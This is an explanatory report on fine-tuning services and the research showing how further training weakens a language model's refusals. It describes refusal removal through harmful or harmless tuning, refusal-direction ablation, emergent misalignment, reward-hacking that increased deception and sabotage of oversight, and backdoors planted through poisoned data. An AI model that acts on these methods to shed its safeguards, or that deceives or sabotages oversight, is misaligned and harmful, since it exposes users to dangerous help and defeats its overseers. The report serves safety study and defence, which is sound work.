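# Security Risks of Fine-Tuning Services and Model Personalisation

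## How fine-tuning and personalisation services work, and who offers them

Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a finished AI model to a narrower purpose, such as answering a shop's customers or sorting legal documents. A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights, and training adjusts them step by step until the model's output is closer to what the trainer wants. The original model is called the base model, and the customised version is called the tuned model. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others sell fine-tuning services, in which the customer sends data through a website or a programming interface (an API) and the provider runs the hardware.

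Providers train their models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, and many add external filters that block dangerous questions or answers. These refusals and filters are the model's safeguards. Fine-tuning creates a security problem because it changes the same weights that produce the refusals. A training job meant to change how a model writes can also change what it refuses, whether or not the customer intended that.

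Some services work on closed models, whose weights stay with the provider, so customers can use their tuned version only through the provider's servers. Others work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain on their own machines.

Customers pay for fine-tuning because it can make a model more accurate at a particular task and cheaper to run. Google Cloud advises developers to try writing better instructions first, and to turn to tuning when instructions fall short and they have about 100 examples or more. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, tuned its small Claude 3 Haiku to moderate comments on internet forums. Accuracy rose from 81.5% to 99.6%, and the tuned model used 85% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers bill for) per query, according to Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). These are the vendor's own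 results on a single task. Tuning often saves money because customers no longer have to send long instructions and sample answers with every request.

### A training job from upload to use

Suppose a furniture shop wants a model to answer customers in its house style, and has 300 old exchanges in which its best staff wrote the replies. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* is a fair guide to what happens next (Gemini is Google's family of models).

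The shop puts its examples into a text file, one per line, each with a customer's message and the reply the shop wants. It then uploads the file to the provider's storage. Google recommends at least 100 to 500 examples, but in December 2025 Google Cloud accepted up to 10 million text examples in a single job for its Gemini 2.5 models. An employee could read the shop's 300 examples in an afternoon, but any check on 10 million has to be automatic.

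The provider checks the data file for formatting problems, such as broken lines and examples that are too long. It can also search the file for content that breaks its rules. This search is the only chance to stop a harmful job before training starts.

The shop then picks a base model and a few settings, mainly the number of epochs (complete passes through the data), the size of each adjustment, and the size of the adapter, a small add-on that holds the changes. Google suggests keeping the defaults for a first job. During training, the service feeds the model a customer's message, compares the model's likely reply with the shop's reply, and shifts the weights slightly to make the shop's reply more probable. It repeats this across the whole file and saves checkpoints, intermediate versions that the shop can compare afterwards.

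To test the tuned model, the shop can hold back some examples and measure how well the model reproduces them. Google also offers an automatic evaluation when training ends, using measures the customer chooses; its sample code uses fluency. Tests like these check whether the model does the shop's job. A model could pass them all after losing some of its refusals, and nobody would notice without also testing it with harmful requests.

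In the last step, serving, the provider places the tuned model at an endpoint, an address to which the shop's software sends requests. If the model is closed, the provider's machines still process every conversation, so filters can keep working even if the model's own refusals have weakened. The shop can later start a second job from the tuned model, which Google calls continuous tuning. The model's behaviour then depends on several datasets, so inspecting the latest file covers only part of its history.

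### Demonstrations, preferences and scores

The furniture shop used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. This method suits tasks where somebody can write down the right output, such as putting reports in a fixed format, labelling emails or keeping a consistent tone. It is also the easiest method to inspect, because the training file contains the answers the customer wants.

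Preference tuning helps when people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can define one. Suppose a museum wants visitor texts that are warm but not gushing. Its editor cannot write a rule for that, but can choose the better of two drafts. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* explains that each training example is a prompt with two answers, one marked as better, and that the model learns to make the preferred answer more probable and the other less probable. Google recommends supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers first.

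The common algorithm for preference tuning is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Its main setting, beta, controls how closely the tuned model keeps to its starting point. Google Cloud recommends values from 0.01 to 0.5 in *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning*. Lower values let the model change more, but at exactly zero it learns nothing. Microsoft lists safety among the qualities that preference tuning can improve, but the same method can also make a model less safe, because the customer decides which answer counts as better.

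In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies a way of scoring answers, and the model learns by trial and error to produce answers that score well. For example, an accounting firm might want a model that turns questions such as "What did we spend on travel in March?" into database queries. The firm writes a few dozen questions and a short program that runs each query and checks the total. The model makes several attempts at each question, the program scores them, and the service adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* recommends the method for reasoning-heavy tasks and for instructions where a set of checks, rather than a single correct answer, defines success.

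Google's scores run from −1 to 1, and a customer can combine up to 16 scoring rules, according to Google Cloud. A rule can be a simple comparison with a known answer, a program, the customer's own web service, or another language model acting as judge. Datasets often contain only dozens to a few hundred prompts, although Amazon accepts up to 20,000, according to AWS's *Fine-tune Amazon Nova models with reinforcement fine-tuning*.

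In a supervised fine-tuning job, the uploaded file shows the behaviour the customer wants. In a reinforcement fine-tuning job, the model writes its own answers during training, and the scoring rule defines much of what the customer wants. A screening system that reads only uploaded examples would therefore miss much of the customer's intention.

### Why custom models are cheap

Training every weight in a large model is expensive, and so is storing a complete copy for each customer. Most services avoid both by using adapters, small sets of added weights that change the model's behaviour while leaving the original weights unchanged. The most common method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

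A model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. For one such matrix W, LoRA produces the version that the tuned model uses, W', like this:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

Training leaves W unchanged and adjusts only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B has 4,096 rows but only r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns, where r is the rank. The product of B and A has the same shape as W, so the two can be added. The fixed number α sets how strongly the product counts in that sum. B usually starts as all zeros, so the tuned model is identical to the base model when training begins.

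The full matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A and B each have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 weights, for a total of 131,072. That is 1/128 of the number in the full matrix, or about 0.8%.

Training fewer parameters limits the changes LoRA can make. It can alter all 16.8 million entries of the matrix, but not independently, because every row of the change is a weighted sum of the same 16 rows in A. Google says that full fine-tuning, which updates all of the model's parameters, can reach higher quality on highly complex tasks. A fully fine-tuned model also costs more to train and serve.

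Adapters make more difference to serving than to training. At two bytes per weight, the full matrix takes up about 34 megabytes and its adapter about a quarter of a megabyte. Storing complete copies for a thousand customers would take 34 gigabytes for this one matrix, and a large model has hundreds of such matrices. With adapters, the provider keeps one shared copy of W, and the thousand adapters take up about 260 megabytes. For each request, the server applies the customer's adapter. Google cites this reuse of its existing serving equipment as a reason for using adapters, although starting with Gemini 3 it charges one and a half times the base price for answers from tuned models.

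So a provider can host thousands of custom models at little extra cost, far more than its safety staff could examine by hand. Freezing the base model protects other customers, who still use W, but everyone who talks to the tuned model gets answers from W'.

### Personalisation beyond the training job

Fine-tuning is one of several techniques for personalisation, which means adapting a model to one user, person or style. The simplest is a stored instruction, such as "answer briefly and in Spanish", that the service adds to each conversation. Memory software picks out facts from past conversations, saves them and supplies them again later. Google's Memory Bank does this with user profiles that a language model fills in and updates, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Adapters can serve individuals as well as companies, and hobbyists share ones that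 make an image model draw in a particular style or reproduce a particular face. Personalisation can go as far as cloning a real person's voice or appearance from recordings or pictures. Google offers voice replication as a preview feature of its Gemini 3.8 speech models.

Stored instructions and memory do not change the model's weights, and a cloned voice can deceive people who have never used the service that made it, so these forms of personalisation carry their own risks.

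### Three sources of danger

Harm from a training job can start with a malicious customer, a careless customer, or an outsider who plants bad data in an honest customer's training data. A measure that works well against one may have no effect on another.

A malicious customer opens an account to remove the model's refusals, for example to get help with computer intrusion that the base model won't give. They control the whole dataset and the settings, and they will use the finished model themselves. They also have every reason to disguise the job and to try again when a check catches it. Identity checks, access limits and monitoring of the finished model are aimed mainly at this kind of customer.

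The careless customer weakens the model's refusals by accident. The furniture shop uploads its polite replies, gets back a model that refuses less reliably, and puts it on a public website, where a stranger asks it something dangerous. Verifying the shop's identity would not help, because the shop is what it claims to be. Searching its file for harmful examples may not help either, because there may be none. Gentler training methods and a safety test before release could help, and this customer would probably welcome both.

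An outsider can attack a fine-tuned model without an account on the fine-tuning service. Many firms gather training data from product reviews, web pages or their own users' feedback, and anyone who can write in those places can plant examples in the data. Security researchers call this data poisoning. The outsider usually controls only a small share of the data and cannot choose the training settings, but the customer is a victim of the attack and will vouch in good faith for a job that contains the planted examples. The useful defences involve checking where the data came from and who could have altered it.

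An experiment in which the attacker writes the entire dataset is good evidence about malicious customers but much weaker evidence about poisoning. A study of fine-tuning on harmless data is evidence about careless customers, but it shows little about how a determined attacker would behave.

### Who offers what in December 2026

In December 2026, a new customer can fine-tune many open-weight models and a few smaller closed ones. The newest closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to be unavailable for fine-tuning.

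OpenAI has gone furthest in withdrawing fine-tuning. *Deprecations*, its list of products being retired, gives the timetable. On 7 May 2026 OpenAI closed self-serve training to organisations that had never used it. On 2 July it restricted access further, to organisations that had run a tuned model within the previous 60 days. The remaining active customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires their base model. The company scheduled tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini for an earlier shutdown, on 23 October 2026.

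OpenAI's notice gives no reason for the withdrawal, so it is poor evidence that the company judged fine-tuning too dangerous to sell. On OpenAI's developer forum, in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a customer quoted an email in which OpenAI said it was "winding down the fine-tuning API and platform". The customer guessed that the motive was to save money, but nothing in the notice supports that either.

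Google moved the other way over the same months. In May 2026 it began a limited preview of supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of its cheaper models. In June a developer posting as Dev_Team1 was still asking for approval to use it, in *Allowlist request*. Google made it generally available in October. The table is based on Google Cloud's notes up to 23 November 2026 and its guide to reinforcement fine-tuning.

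| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | General availability, 19 October 2026 | Supported through a beta interface |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | General availability, 19 October 2026 | Public preview since 15 June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | General availability, 19 October 2026 | Not listed |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | General availability, 20 November 2026 | Not listed |
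| Gemini 4 models | Not listed | Not listed |

Google's sample code for preference tuning also uses Gemini 3.5 Flash. The announcements of general availability mention no approval step for supervised tuning. However, customers must request access to Google's distillation service, and only approved organisations can use the Gemini versions for cybersecurity work. All four tunable Gemini 3 models are Flash models, whereas Google's list a year earlier included the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* shows that Google also tunes open-weight models, including its own Gemma 4.

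Anthropic has offered only limited access to fine-tuning. It introduced fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku in July 2024 through Bedrock, Amazon's platform for hosted models, and said its technique preserved the Claude 3 family's low risk of harmful outputs. When the feature left preview that November, Bedrock was the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude and offered it only in Amazon's Oregon region, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). Nearly two years later, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed Haiku as the only tunable Claude model and Oregon as the only region. Amazon then retired Claude 3 Haiku in Oregon on 10 September 2026, according to AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku*. That seems to leave no Claude model that the public can fine-tune, though this is an inference from the list and the retirement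 date, and Anthropic could have private arrangements with large customers.

Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models, through its own platform, Foundry. In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that customers could run reinforcement fine-tuning on o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, from more than a dozen regions and at lower prices, with models from the GPT-4.1 family available as graders. In May Microsoft (2026) moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 to "gated" general availability, which means it is fully supported but access is restricted. For preference tuning, Microsoft lists GPT-4o and three GPT-4.1 models. Microsoft was still expanding what its customers could do with OpenAI's models three weeks after OpenAI closed its own platform to new users.

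Amazon has the broadest catalogue of the large cloud companies. In mid-2026, customers could fine-tune Haiku, five of Amazon's own Nova models, two older Titan models and seven of Meta's Llama models on Bedrock. Nova 2 Lite also supports reinforcement fine-tuning. For companies that want deeper changes, Amazon sells Nova Forge, which VentureBeat describes as a way to build custom versions of Nova and run them on Bedrock. A separate Amazon product, SageMaker AI, added 12 open-weight models in March 2026, which customers can train with all three methods without managing servers, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026). The models come from Alibaba's Qwen series, the Chinese company DeepSeek, Meta and OpenAI, so developers whom OpenAI now turns away can still train its gpt-oss-120b on Amazon's machines.

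The newest of these services gives customers the most control. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, launched Tinker in October 2025 with a waiting list, and opened it to everyone on 12 December, as it announced in Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*. The services described so far ask for a dataset and then run a fixed procedure. Tinker's customers write the training procedure themselves and call on the company's hardware through four functions, which Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) lists:

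- `sample` generates text from the model in its current state.
- `forward_backward` runs a batch of data through the model and works out in which direction each trainable weight should move.
- `optim_step` makes that move.
- `save_state` stores the result, so that training can resume later.

A customer can build any of the usual fine-tuning methods from these parts. Supervised fine-tuning repeats the middle two functions over a set of examples. Reinforcement fine-tuning calls `sample` first, scores the answers with the customer's own code, and passes the scored answers on.

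Tinker began with 14 text-only models from the Qwen and Llama series. In its first year Thinking Machines Lab added more than 20, including models from DeepSeek, Nvidia's Nemotron series, the Chinese Kimi and GLM series, and its own Inkling. By October 2026 the models ranged from 4 billion to 1 trillion weights, most accepted images, and Inkling also accepted audio. The first users were researchers who wanted to avoid managing their own hardware. Companies followed, and the lab shifted its work towards speed, security and serving finished models to meet their demands. The lab believes few people customised models before because no platform was versatile, reliable, fast and cheap enough. It is making a commercial bet on that view, even though OpenAI left the market in the same year.

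Tinker also lets training begin before the customer has uploaded all the data, so the provider may not be able to check the full dataset first. The customer's code can send data one batch at a time and choose each batch based on the result of the last. The provider can still inspect batches as they arrive and test the model versions that customers save.

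## Why further training can weaken a model's safeguards

Further training can quickly undo a model's trained refusals, sometimes with data that contains nothing harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they tuned through OpenAI's own service, and Llama-2 7B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They wrote 330 requests that the two companies' policies prohibit, gave them to each model before and after tuning, and had GPT-4 grade the replies. A model's harmful compliance rate is the share of such requests that it answers instead of refusing.

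Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than 20 cents. Ten examples raised Llama-2's rate from 0.3% to 50.0%, and a hundred raised it to 80.0%. The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had learned to comply with harmful requests in general rather than just memorising a few answers.

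Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the models' safeguards. One pass through Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama-2's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Larger weight adjustments and smaller batches generally weakened the safeguards further. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than the rest.

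### What later studies confirmed and corrected

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), Fraser and colleagues found the same erosion in Mistral-7B, a French open-weight model. Two other papers give figures that can be set alongside those from 2023. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), by Qi, Panda and colleagues, has the same lead author as the 2023 study. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), by Guo, Chen and colleagues, used just 100 randomly chosen Alpaca examples. All the training data in the table is harmless. Because the studies used different judges and settings, it is safest to compare only the two percentages within a row.

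| Model and training method | Training data | Harmful compliance before | After | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's service | Everyday instructions | 5.5% | 31.8% | Qi and colleagues, 2023 |
| Llama-2 7B, all weights | Everyday instructions | 0.3% | 16.1% | Qi and colleagues, 2023 |
| Llama-2 7B | Dialogue summaries | 1.5% | 23.4% | Qi and colleagues, 2024 |
| Llama-2 7B | School maths | 1.5% | 3.3% | Qi and colleagues, 2024 |
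| Gemma 1.1 7B | Dialogue summaries | 1.8% | 2.0% | Qi and colleagues, 2024 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | School maths | 1.8% | 2.9% | Qi and colleagues, 2024 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, all weights | 100 everyday instructions | 6.2% | 75.4% | Guo and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1 8B, LoRA | 100 everyday instructions | 6.2% | 2.4% | Guo and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all weights | 100 everyday instructions | 7.3% | 63.6% | Guo and colleagues |
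| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 100 everyday instructions | 7.3% | 4.5% | Guo and colleagues |

The finding still holds for newer models, but much less uniformly than the 2023 paper suggested. Training on the dialogue summaries that brought Llama-2's figure to 23.4% barely affected Google's Gemma. Training on maths problems had little effect on either model.

The 75.4% figure also deserves somewhat less weight, because the same 100 examples cut Llama-3.1's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. A customer who tested the model would probably notice the decline. Qwen is more worrying because it lost under five points on MMLU, yet its figure for harmful requests still rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

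Most fine-tuning services use adapters, but it is unclear whether these protect a model's safeguards. Guo and colleagues found that training with LoRA on 100 examples kept harmful compliance at or below its starting level. With 5,000 examples, harmful compliance reached 44.8% in Llama-3.1 but only 9.1% in Qwen. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (Yoon, Jeung and colleagues, 2026) reports that LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on the same Llama-3.1 8B model, at 84.6% against 63.3%. That study used preference tuning, while Guo and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, and the settings also differed. Providers can't assume that using adapters makes a fine-tuning job safe.

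*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, reaches a similar conclusion across a wider range of attacks. The effects depended heavily on the model and did not grow steadily with its size. Some attacks that edit weights directly had become much less effective on modern open-weight models. But fine-tuning on harmless data could still weaken refusals in the models tested, so that result has held up better than several deliberate attacks.

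### The first words of an answer

A model's refusals tend to begin with the same few words. On the 330 test requests, Llama-2 7B Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a version of Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Text that starts by declining rarely goes on to give instructions. In their 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues argued that safety training relies on this shortcut, mainly changing the probabilities of the first few words, from which the rest of the refusal follows.

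The researchers tested the idea on versions of Llama-2 and Gemma that had never had safety training. On their own, Llama-2 gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests and Gemma to 85.4%. When the researchers supplied the opening words of a refusal and let the model continue, harmful replies fell to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama-2, depending on the wording, and to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. A few opening words therefore produced most of the effect of safety training. The researchers also compared the probabilities that models with and without safety training gave to each word of harmful answers. These differed greatly for the first few words and much less for later ones.

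If the safeguard mostly affects the opening of a response, brief training can remove it. Supervised fine-tuning makes larger adjustments when the model gives the example answer a lower probability. A safety-trained model gives the opening of a harmful answer a very low probability, so training adjusts that part most. When Llama-2 was tuned on 100 harmful examples, its rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

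There is also causal evidence. When the probabilities of the first five tokens were kept close to their original values during training, harmful examples raised the rate to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary training. With the same constraint, training on harmless dialogue summaries raised it to 3.2% instead of 23.4%. Harmless answers also begin by complying, and the model could carry that opening over to requests it used to decline.

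This account explains little about how a model determines which requests to decline. Some internal process must detect that a request is harmful before the model starts to apologise.

### One control for harmful and harmless refusals

While a language model reads a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) averaged the activations that harmful requests produce and subtracted the average for harmless ones, which gave them a direction in the space of possible activations. Removing that direction largely disabled refusals on 100 harmful instructions, while adding it made models refuse harmless ones.

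Later work complicated this picture, but its practical point still holds. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) examined 11 sets of prompts that models decline for different reasons, such as being dangerous or hateful, lacking information, or asking for something the model can't do. Each set had its own direction, and the similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet pushing a model along any of these directions had much the same effect, because refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal.

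Removing the safety direction had the opposite effect. Wrongful refusals of harmless prompts fell towards zero, and refusals of harmful prompts collapsed too. Models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. Over-refusal is therefore tightly coupled to safety refusals, and other refusals are less so. This is a problem for customers, who most often want to remove over-refusal.

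These experiments changed activations directly, whereas fine-tuning changes weights, so they show only that there is a shared control that training could disturb. Guo and colleagues looked for this disturbance by measuring, at each layer, how strongly a model tended towards refusing or complying with a harmful request. After tuning on 100 harmless examples, the refusal signal still rose through the layers as before, but the compliance signal rose earlier and ended higher. Copying the final layer's activations from the original model into the tuned one restored 96.9% of the original tendency towards refusal. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the final layer's activations almost determine the next word, whatever caused the change.

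How easily refusals come back is better evidence. Ten safety examples reduced harmful compliance to 0% after the 100-example fine-tuning job, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example job. Ten examples could hardly teach a model from scratch what counts as dangerous. A model that refused everything would also score 0%, so the figure is most informative alongside a test for over-refusal. Without any retraining, starting each reply with a fixed apology cut harmful compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% in a version of Llama-3.1 with extra safety training, but only from 85.7% to 34.9% in a version with less safety training.

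*Minionese* (2026) describes a compatible finding by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who identified one direction in a model's activations for recognising harm and a separate one for refusing. A model could still recognise a request as harmful after its refusal had been suppressed. On this view, the tuned model keeps the knowledge its safeguard relied on, but that knowledge has less influence on its reply.

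### How preference tuning can suppress refusals in general

Suppose the furniture shop's model declines to tell a customer how to kill woodworm, apparently because of the word "kill". The shop would like fewer refusals of that kind. Preference tuning seems made for the job: take harmless questions, mark the helpful answer as better and the refusal as worse, and train. The trouble comes from the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For DPO it is:

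L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. π is the probability the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability the base model gave it. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β (beta) is DPO's main setting. The expression in square brackets measures how far the gap between the two answers has widened since training began, and the loss shrinks as the gap widens.

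Training can widen the gap by making the good answer more probable or the refusal less probable. On a harmless question, the good answer's probability has almost no room to rise. In a simplified case, the base model answers the woodworm question 95% of the time and refuses 5% of the time, and training cuts refusals to 0.05%. The answer's probability rises from 0.95 to 0.9995, which adds log(0.9995/0.95), or about 0.05, to the bracket. The refusal's probability falls by a factor of 100, which adds log(100), or about 4.6. With β at 0.1, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.49, and about 99% of the widening comes from making the refusal less likely. Because the logarithm of a probability can't rise above 0 but can fall without limit, training can keep making refusals less likely long after the helpful answer is nearly certain.

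Training a model to refuse harmless requests less often also makes it less likely to refuse harmful ones, because both kinds of refusal rely on the same internal mechanisms. Yoon and colleagues measured this while training Llama-3.1 8B. The preferred answers remained highly probable throughout, while the rejected refusals became steadily less probable. Refusals of harmful requests also became less probable, although they appeared nowhere in the training data.

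The next experiment tested a goal an ordinary customer might have, which was to reduce wrongful refusals. Llama-3.1 8B was trained to prefer answering harmless test questions that it had wrongly refused. Its wrongful refusals on a set of 250 harmless questions fell from 22 (8.8%) to one (0.4%), but its harmful compliance rose from 11.3% to 87.3%. The 250 questions seem to include the ones used in training, so the drop in refusals may overstate the benefit to the customer. The rise in harmful compliance does not have this problem, because the harmful test requests were new to the model.

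A control in a related experiment on GPT-4o supports this explanation. Training the model to prefer answers over refusals raised its harmful compliance rate from about 12% to 59.1%. When the rejected responses were not refusals, the rate rose only to 21.0%. Suppressing refusals therefore accounts for most of the increase, but perhaps not all of it. The three GPT-4.1 models that OpenAI offered for preference tuning ended up with rates between 54.8% and 81.7%.

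Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model in the same direction as preference tuning, but more weakly. The team compared the weight changes from harmless training with the changes that would make Llama-3.1 answer harmful requests, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). Preference tuning scored 0.158 and a supervised method 0.072. Compared with the changes that would make the model refuse harmful requests, preference tuning scored −0.135 and the supervised method 0.009, which is close to no relation. These values are small, but training repeats the push many times. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examines when supervised training on harmless requests that a model had refused also leads it to answer harmful ones.

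### Forgetting

Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they train only on new ones, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. A fine-tuning file for a shop or a law firm rarely contains any refusals of dangerous requests, so training on it does not reinforce the model's ability to refuse them. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of safety during fine-tuning as a form of catastrophic forgetting. Llama-2 and Mistral became less safe after training on maths, code and judging the sentiment of sentences, and the loss was greater when the training data also included some harmful examples.

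The order of training matters, as we would expect if the model is forgetting its safety training. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ung et al.) reports that, in a sequence of two jobs, safeguards were damaged more when the task came after the safety training than when it came before. Customers nearly always train in the more harmful order, because the provider has already done its safety training. Those who start a new job from an already tuned model expose its safeguards to this damage again.

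Further training can weaken a model's safeguards before its behaviour visibly changes. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracked the weights throughout training on harmless data and found a cumulative drift towards unsafe directions, to which some examples contributed more than others. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) points to models that stayed stable for several training steps and then failed rapidly. A customer who finds refusals intact at an early checkpoint therefore has little evidence that they will be intact in the final model.

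A customer could try to leave out the most damaging examples, but in one experiment this helped far too little. Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones inside the model do unusual harm (He et al., 2024), so Guo and colleagues picked the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. Llama-3.1 still reached 52.7% after training on these, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples.

Forgetting seems to account for more of the loss in larger fine-tuning jobs. After training on 5,000 examples with all weights updated, Llama-3.1's MMLU score fell to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the model had clearly forgotten much of what it knew. Forgetting explains the loss less well after 100 examples, because ten safety examples restored the refusals. The LoRA runs fall in between. With 5,000 examples, Llama-3.1 kept an MMLU score of 65.3% while its harmful compliance rate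 reached 44.8%. It had lost many refusals but almost none of its general knowledge, which suggests that refusals are easier to remove than most of what a model has learnt.

### When narrow training spreads

In all these cases the tuned model answers requests that it should refuse. Betley and colleagues (2025) found a stranger failure when they tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

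Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. When they trained GPT-4o on correct answers to the same programming requests, the misalignment did not appear. The flaws in the answers were therefore responsible, and neither the subject matter nor the extra training was enough by itself.

The researchers repeated the comparison in eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They wrote 6,000 questions for each field and generated a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to every question. They then measured misalignment by giving the models 44 unrelated prompts and counting replies that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong advice in any field produced misalignment, while training on correct advice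 did not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, one model tuned on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which is a concern because a real company is likely to have subtle errors in its files.

Forgetting safety training can't be the whole explanation, because a version of GPT-4o that had never learnt to refuse harmful requests became misaligned to a similar degree after the same training.

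The researchers' own explanation starts with the text that models learn from before any safety training, which contains many characters, some of them vicious. A model trained to give bad advice can fit the examples by strengthening its representation of the sort of character who would give it, which also affects its answers on subjects other than cars. To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into separate features, many of which correspond to something a person can recognise. Out of 2.1 million features, they shortlisted the 1,000 whose activation had risen most after training on bad examples, then found ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. Strengthening the most effective one, which they labelled a "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the tuned models.

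Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Adjusting a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and repeatedly found stories of villains and domination. The evidence for the persona explanation is good, because adjusting the features changes behaviour in both directions. It is less clear whether the features represent personas or a looser mix of hostile and sarcastic writing.

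*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compares several other explanations that remain open. Orgad and colleagues describe the effect as the release of harmful abilities that earlier training had compressed. Soligo and colleagues found that general misalignment is an easier and more stable solution for a model to learn than misalignment in one narrow field. Zhang and colleagues' own tests, mostly on Qwen models with 32 billion weights, fit Soligo and colleagues' finding fairly well. Misalignment usually grew as the model fitted its narrow training data more closely, and changing the training schedule did not produce a model that learnt the data without becoming misaligned.

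In the same study, the models' behaviour before safety training explained only a little of their later misalignment. Question by question, the correlation between the earlier behaviour and the misaligned behaviour was about 0.3 on the larger test sets, which means the earlier behaviour accounts for roughly 9% of the variation (0.3 squared).

It is hard to say how often this happens to real customers, because most of the experiments use deliberately wrong answers written by another model. When Wang and colleagues used data written by people, they saw broad misalignment only when the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the starting model was already slightly misaligned. Zhang and colleagues used real chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and so, to a lesser extent, did the most upvoted. The result for upvoted answers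 is hard to reconcile with the finding that correct advice did not cause misalignment, so the experiment is worth repeating.

Reinforcement learning can also cause misalignment, as the OpenAI team found when it trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. Training on real programming tasks in which the model learnt to exploit the grader did not cause broad misalignment, but it did increase deception and sabotage of oversight. A customer who writes a careless scoring rule could reward that sort of behaviour without having any bad examples in the training data.

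On ordinary test questions, training on about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused. But Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment can survive such repairs and return when a prompt resembles the original training material.

### Poisoned customer data

An outsider who tampers with a customer's data would usually want to create a backdoor, which means the tuned model acts normally until some cue appears in the input. Backdoors can be very selective. In one of the 2024 experiments by Qi and colleagues, a tuned Llama-2 answered 90.9% of harmful requests when the cue was present and 7.6% when it was absent.

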